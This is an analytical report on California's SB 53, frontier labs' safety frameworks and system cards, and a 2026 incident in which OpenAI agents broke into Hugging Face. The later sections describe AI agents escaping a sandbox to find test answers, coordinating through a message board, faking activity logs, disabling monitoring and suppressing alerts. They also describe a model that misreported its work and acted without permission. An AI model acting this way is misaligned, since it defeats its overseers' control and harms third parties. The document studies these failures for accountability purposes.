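The pattern extends beyond these five. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Some may have published or updated theirs because they expected regulation, which comparing dates would not show. But Anthropic's policy is two years older than SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025. The major American labs had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to maintain such frameworks, and that promise explains most of the documents better than the bill does.

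CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more ambitious state proposals on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Such a law will produce few new documents, because companies can already meet most of it.

SB 53 did have a noticeable effect on content. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. Its binding compliance framework still has to cover all of these because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers are another addition, though the missing ratings in its system cards suggest that the tiers have not yet had much influence on what it publishes about each model.

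Release reports also predate the law. Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing system cards before 2026, so a new card is not evidence that the law had an effect. Better evidence would be a company reporting on a model it would previously have released without a report. A Google case suggests that the law has not ended such unreported releases. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

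Google's framework requires a new evaluation when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. Google told the Midas Project that the update ran on the older model, that the earlier evaluations therefore applied, and that it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. According to Gallagher, the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had a substantially modified model for seven days before Google published the report that was due at release. Google disputes that Deep Think was running on the new model, and outsiders cannot check.

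The law's main effect so far may be that a company can be fined for breaking its own safety rules. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, and critics could only complain. Since January 2026, breaking such a rule in a binding framework could lead to a fine. But xAI could avoid the fine by deleting the number from its framework, as long as it published the change and its reason.

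## What system cards and revised frameworks leave out

SB 53 requires large labs to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, which they can do in a system card. The lab chooses which tests to run, which results to highlight and what to compare them with, so it can mislead readers without writing anything false. It has similar freedom when it describes changes to its safety framework. Model releases by Google and xAI show the problem with system cards, and a September 2026 study measured how much companies leave out when they describe their framework revisions.

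### Google's Deep Think update

When Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026, it published the benchmark results in a technical note, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which even explains why a few competitors' scores are missing. Google published no safety results and relied on its earlier tests of Gemini 3 Pro, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

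According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google then corrected its initial statement. It maintained that its framework did not require new tests for the update, but said it had run some anyway and would share them shortly. A week after the update, Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which describes a full safety evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". Like the Midas Project, Mowshowitz concluded that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would explain the jump in its scores. If so, Google had defended the release by citing tests of a weaker model.

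The new results were fairly reassuring. Google's framework sets a critical level for each danger and a lower alert threshold. While a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next scheduled test will reach the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for every danger except cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the cyberattack threshold, and Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the critical level.

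The update therefore probably did little harm, but nobody outside Google could have known that on the day of release. Someone who relied on the older tests would also have missed some gains. The average score on AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human baseline. The new model also succeeded almost every time on three tests of whether a model understands its own situation, which no earlier model had solved consistently.

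Even the later card gives readers little to check. It includes the 1.27 score but not the score that would have triggered an alert, and it refers readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro for more detail on the evaluations. Mowshowitz thought these summaries were much better than nothing but unacceptable for a model this capable.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had focused on the wrong problem. Deep Think gets better answers partly by using more computing power on each question, and anyone willing to pay could build a similar system around an existing model. Brown argued that labs should estimate what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing per task. On this view, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with more computing power in the first place. This is a weak defence of the release, because Brown was writing when people believed that Deep Think still ran on the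 older model. But it is a good criticism of system cards in general, because a lab that tests a model only at ordinary settings can understate what a determined user could get out of it.

### xAI's honesty limit

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is unusual in setting a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK test. MASK tests a model on each question twice, first with neutral wording and then under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model contradicts what it appears to believe.

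xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports the 71.9% rate of the coding model that broke this limit, but never mentions the limit itself. It acknowledges that the rate was higher than that of Grok 4, xAI's general model, and suggests that safety training may be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer any question without a clear criminal purpose. The company concluded that the result did not raise serious concerns because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. But the framework's rule made no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use this one for general chat.

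The card's evidence also supports only part of its overall conclusion. xAI judged that the model posed a low risk of both malicious use and loss of control because it did worse than Grok 4 on tests of biology, chemistry and hacking. That is a reasonable argument about malicious use. But in its own framework, xAI treats deception as a possible contributor to loss of control, and this model did worse than Grok 4 on deception. Gallagher argues that the danger is, if anything, greater for a coding model, because it acts on a computer as well as answering questions.

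This is almost purely selective framing. Every figure in the card may be accurate, but a reader would have to know the framework to see that xAI had broken its own rule. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, noticed the breach and pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the company had not directly acknowledged it. The story reached the press in The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the same week California's governor signed SB 53.

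Keeping to the limit might not have made the model much safer. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. If so, the rule would be a case of means–ends decoupling even if xAI followed it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest or just trained it to do better on MASK, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

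### Do the tests support the conclusions?

Google and xAI each used test scores to support a claim about danger, such as "critical level not reached" or "low risk". Outsiders need more than the scores to check a claim like this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, divides such claims into five types and lists the evidence needed to check each one, along with what labs usually withhold. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers published test results into a common format. The system does not include a judgment of whether a score is good enough, because that depends on how people will use the model and which rules apply.

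The closest thing to a full check is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026), which reviews one document. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue their own goals while deceiving the people in charge. The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0 to break the argument into claims and evidence, and found substantive new concerns that affected how much the case could support.

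According to another version, *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case*, the review took six people about one day a week for three months. That is about four months of one person's work on a single public argument. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond clarifying the main claim at the start and inviting comments on a draft. OpenAI alone released major models in June, July and September 2026, so volunteers could not review every system card this thoroughly. Nobody seems to have done a similar check across many cards, so there is no good estimate of how often the cards' conclusions go beyond the evidence.

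### What labs do not report

Researchers have measured how much companies disclose, which is easier than judging what the disclosures prove. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The scores fell into three clusters, at about 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford University, 2025).

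The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, so a company that published the same information as before could have lost points. It also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Some scores still fell sharply. Meta's dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it. The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it is most useful as a baseline for later editions.

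System cards also contain little about models that only a lab's staff use. These models may write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next model, so a flaw in one could spread to its successors. SB 53 requires regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for labs to report how they have used their models. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) points out that neither specifies which facts a lab must include. One lab could report how much of its models' work a person checks, while another could write only that staff use AI under appropriate supervision.

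Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures about internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor for, and how would it respond to them?
- How far ahead of the public models are the internal ones in the areas that matter?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the lab's training systems does a human expert review, and how?

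The last question would probably be the most useful to regulators, because they could compare the resulting figure across labs and over time, as tax authorities do with profit per employee. If the share fell from 80% to 10% in a year, regulators could ask the lab why.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a separate report at least every 90 days, because system cards accompany model releases and would miss research that continues between releases. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, and that pressure to publish could make labs reluctant to examine their own practices closely. They did not measure how much labs currently disclose. They note that Anthropic has already published some details, including that its staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's development, so at least some of this disclosure is feasible.

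### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

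| Area | Peer ceiling | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet identified. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Companies often used phrases like "may consider" for their most important decisions, such as whether to pause development.

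The low absolute scores reflect the benchmark as much as the labs, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The peer ceiling is stronger evidence because it measures companies only against promises a competitor has already made. The study also scored documents rather than conduct, and a lab may do more than it puts in writing. SB 53 gives labs some reason to leave practices out of their documents, because a lab can break only the promises it publishes.

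These frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect, and several companies have since rewritten theirs. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading labs had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules for who makes decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for strict measures against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so a more neutral count of the changes is useful.

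### Counting the changes that companies do not announce

For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's own description of what it had changed. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

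A commitment here is any statement that a company will, may or does follow some practice. A change to one is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Rewording that leaves all of these the same does not count. Zhu then asked what someone would learn about each material change from the company's own account, such as a changelog or blog post, without comparing the two versions. There were three possible answers:

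- **Announced:** the account tells the reader that this commitment changed and in which direction.
- **Partly announced:** it mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not how it changed.
- **Silent:** it gives no sign of the change.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

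lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, made 42 material changes to the first. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. It did not fully announce 57% of the changes (the strict rate) and did not announce 24% at all (the lenient rate).

OpenAI announced that its revised framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It made other changes without announcing them, including one to outsiders' access. In the first version, OpenAI promised to continue enabling research and government access to its models for testing. The second version leaves the use of outside evaluators to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentions the difference.

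Microsoft only partly announced one change in the 2026 revision of its framework. It had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. The changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" and does not mention that the reviews will be less frequent. The change also suggests that a legal minimum can lead a company to lower a more ambitious voluntary promise towards that minimum.

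Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
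| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Long explanations did not help much. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its move to version 3.0, including its reasons for giving up its commitment to pause, but fully identified only 28 of the 86 changes. It did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates, although eight revisions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

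### Weaker promises and quieter changes

The other four revisions were xAI's, and the company published no account of any of them. One, the June 2026 update, replaced the numerical honesty limit with general criteria for acceptable risk, and some of its terminology comes from the EU's Code of Practice. The limit was still in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version that the company wrote to comply with SB 53. If the change was material in the law's sense, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days.

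Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases, or 75%, they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. When they are counted, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Companies appear to have been loosening their old promises while adding new ones, and the figures do not show whether the new promises are worth more than the old.

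Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. In its best-known change, the response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The policy changed less than the new wording suggests, because the old version already told Meta to reduce the risk to moderate levels, and the new one still bars release unless strong evidence shows that safeguards have done so. Meta also stated the change plainly in its changelog. Of all the revisions, Meta's is the one that new laws are most likely to have made fuller, although the count can't show why Meta added the commitments or whether it follows them.

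Companies were less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one of its thresholds for automated AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It changed this to acceleration "from historical rates", which is much harder to test, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

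On the lenient measure the gap almost disappears, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings, so companies left out the two kinds of change about equally often. When they did mention a weakening, they were more likely than with strengthenings to name the topic without saying how the promise had changed. The strict gap is also less certain than it looks, because Zhu's significance test treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share authors and a changelog.

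SB 53 has not made companies' accounts noticeably more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, while the share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. The comparison is a poor test of the law because the later group includes three companies missing from the earlier one. Of the two companies with revisions in both periods, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

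### Decoupling or inattention

Zhu considers two explanations for the pattern. The first is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called "structural secrecy" in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Specialists in a large organisation each see only part of the work, so nobody sees how far the whole has drifted from its rules. The people who write a changelog would then list the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. This would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why companies are less clear about changes that weaken their frameworks.

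Decoupling would explain that difference. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that an organisation that depends on looking responsible will advertise what it adds to its formal structure and talk less about what it loosens. Zhu thinks this fits the evidence better but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they designed.

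Zhu is right to be cautious. The study found that Meta did not fully identify 42 of the 57 commitments it added, though it had no obvious reason to hide them. Inattention probably explains much of the silence, and decoupling explains at most the extra vagueness about weaker promises. Because the study only compares documents, it can show that a company's account of its promises differs from the promises themselves, but not whether the company keeps them.

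### How reliable the count is

The study's main weakness is that language models did most of the coding. Versions of Claude classified all 710 commitments in the first pass, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then checked 244 of the commitments individually and a sample of the rest. Claude models also did the repeat runs that tested the coding's reliability. No person other than Zhu, who wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test, coded the data independently.

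The models agreed closely on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items, and their agreement with Zhu on this question was below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

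The lenient rate is the least secure of the headline figures. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate counts both categories as unidentified, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. But it would be 49% if Zhu treated each section of a framework as one unit. In every version, companies leave a large share of their changes unclear.

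### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, and the EU's Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement by writing that it has made its safeguards "more flexible", without telling readers which promises it has loosened. Zhu proposes that companies should also have to list every material change to their commitments and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment.

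The simplest way to show changes is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions but not for its largest, to version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that its redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries failed to fully identify two of them. But a redline does not show which edits matter, so a company could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial ones. Because that would be ceremonial compliance with the new duty, the proposal also asks for the direction of each change.

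Outsiders can already compare versions themselves, but only if they have both. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, its binding document under SB 53, has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so the public can no longer check the changelog against them. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies had replaced a file with a changed text under the same web address or version number, and two of these included material changes. A rule requiring companies to list changes would also need to require them to keep old versions public.

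The EU could act without a new law. Companies that have signed the Code must send the AI Office each update within five business days, so its staff could compare the versions and publish the list of changes themselves.

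## The Hugging Face incident and the limits of incident reporting

System cards describe models as labs release them, with their safeguards on, but the event that tested SB 53 most severely in its first year began in an internal evaluation with the safeguards off. In July 2026, OpenAI disabled the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure how good they were at hacking. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

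Some of the AI agents involved had set up a message board. About 1,200 agents found it, and about 700 went on to join the attack, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing data or models, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

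### How the attack became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident, in which another unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar escapes.

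The public therefore heard first from the victim. California requires hacked companies to disclose certain data breaches, but no law required a lab to tell the public that its own models had done the hacking.

OpenAI published a detailed report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI research nonprofit, published an independent one at about the same time. OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is useful evidence of what the agents did, including faking parts of their activity logs, but it leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know about the company.

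In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it.

### Why nobody had to report it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the attack with each kind of critical safety incident in the Act:

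| Critical safety incident | What happened in July | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | Agents broke into computers at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Agents accessed five customer datasets | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Harm from loss of control | OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents | Death or injury |
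| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their logs and left one another secret messages | Possibly nothing, depending on how one judges the risk |

The first three categories are easy to rule out, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small by the Act's standards. The deception category is a much closer call. The Act exempts only tests designed to provoke the deception itself, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. A test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April fits the exemption better. A researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did, and then went further than the researcher had asked.

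If the exemption does not apply, the question is whether the agents' deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on another company and hid some of their activity from their developer, which is roughly how people who worry about loss of control expect a disaster to start. But the agents seem to have been trying only to get the answers to a test, and they did little damage. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 excludes some security breaches at AI companies by design, but that does not settle the question. The office's conclusion is defensible, though a stricter agency could have reached the opposite one.

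The injury requirement was a late addition to the bill. A California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer, says the new amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to the categories for model weights and loss of control. Without those words, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack as a loss of control.

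New York's bill was broader before the state amended its law to bring it closer to California's. The bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for its sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that these could include events that had not yet hurt anyone.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits. Wiener is judging his own bill, and he was running for Congress when he made the claim.

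A broader reporting duty would not have alerted the state to the July attack much sooner, because SB 53 allows 15 days for a report and OpenAI went public within days of finding out. Labs also cannot report incidents they have not noticed. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR testified to Congress that many frontier labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. The duty would have made more difference to incidents that OpenAI knew about but did not disclose.

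### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked that SB 53 cover models in training or testing and require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. According to Constantin, the company defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

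This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the model that posted to GitHub, or a later incident in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, because neither seems to have exposed another company's secrets. But near misses like these escapes would give a regulator the earliest warning.

OpenAI had some self-interest in asking. Disclosure had already embarrassed the company, and a legal duty would expose its competitors to the same embarrassment, much as the oil company Total wanted American firms to publish their payments too. The request was still a concession from a company that had opposed the law.

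There is no sign that any amendment followed. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the law's gaps, a spokeswoman replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

### The state's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

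The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering people by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI and others have since identified attacks by OpenAI's agents on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

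The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The Act does not appear on the complaint's cover or in its opening account of the case. Xinhua's report and Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, name only unfair competition and public nuisance as grounds. SB 53 could still come up if the state argues that OpenAI's "unlawful" business practices include breaches of it.

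This is surprising, because some of the allegations resemble a breach of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire, these include the continuous monitoring called for in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If true, this is the kind of policy–practice decoupling that SB 53 penalises. But OpenAI had published its more loosely worded Frontier Governance Framework in May, so the state would probably have had to argue first about which document was binding. The unfair competition law avoids that argument, and it also covers misleading statements about any safety practice, whether or not they concern catastrophic risk.

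The state is seeking small fines of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a court to order changes to its practices. Such an order could matter far more than the fines, because a judge could then enforce specific safeguards.

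### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the state, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

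OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told AP that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since July to understand and address the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. In the remarks AP printed, he did not explain why so many incidents were unpublished.

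Many of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden web page and one that breaks into a hospital's database could both count as a loss of control, and neither figure measures severity. Still, the gap shows how little outsiders can learn from the incidents a lab chooses to publish. The state learned the larger number by investigating after a victim had gone public.

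Pusateri has a point about OpenAI being singled out. Mission Local reports that systems at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, mostly by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures partly reflect which models the institute tested and how often. But OpenAI's agents caused the best-known attack, and the state says the company obstructed its inquiries, so the state had reasons to sue it first.

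The suit may still discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's own publications as evidence, including its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. As of late July, Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed no escapes, which could mean that they had none, had not noticed any or had kept quiet. A lab that had kept quiet could conclude from the OpenAI case that silence is safer. A clear legal duty to report would weaken this incentive by making silence illegal.

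California's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents, due in January, will presumably leave out the Hugging Face attack.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it used the time to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen the training that teaches models to respect restrictions. It held back some larger training runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then took extra time on safety.

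By the time OpenAI released Astra in September, it had begun monitoring its models' full activity, including their written reasoning. It also required a model to pass an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it. These changes cover OpenAI's own use of its models, where the July failure happened. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released models would have stopped the attack, but it had switched them off for the July test.

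OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that its agents had escaped. It planted tempting targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, went after the targets in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of harmful cyber requests disguised to get past safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and a model that behaves well on one familiar kind of trap may not behave well elsewhere.

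The improvement did not last. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release after internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

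### Publicity, legal threat or the company's own judgement

The pauses and new safeguards are changes in conduct, so they are better evidence than a revised document. But accounting researchers would call them real effects only if a duty to disclose caused them. SB 53's incident reports cannot have caused them directly, because the state decided that the July attack did not have to be reported.

The attack and the publicity around it probably explain the first pause, since OpenAI's spokesperson linked the two directly. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but there is no sign that it stopped training then. However, the July attack was much more serious than anything known from the spring, so it might have prompted a pause even if Hugging Face had kept quiet. OpenAI paused the model that posted to GitHub before disclosing that incident, which suggests it sometimes acts before outsiders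 know about a problem.

Anthropic, a rough comparison, had also reported escapes, but in mid-August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Publicity about escapes was evidently not enough to make every lab pause. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had different incidents and models, and Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards.

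OpenAI's own framework also played a part. On 7 August the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. In February it had read the same framework narrowly to justify releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards, but this time it assumed the danger was present and accepted a delay. Astra's greater capability may explain some of the difference, but the attack three weeks earlier had also made a narrow reading much harder to defend.

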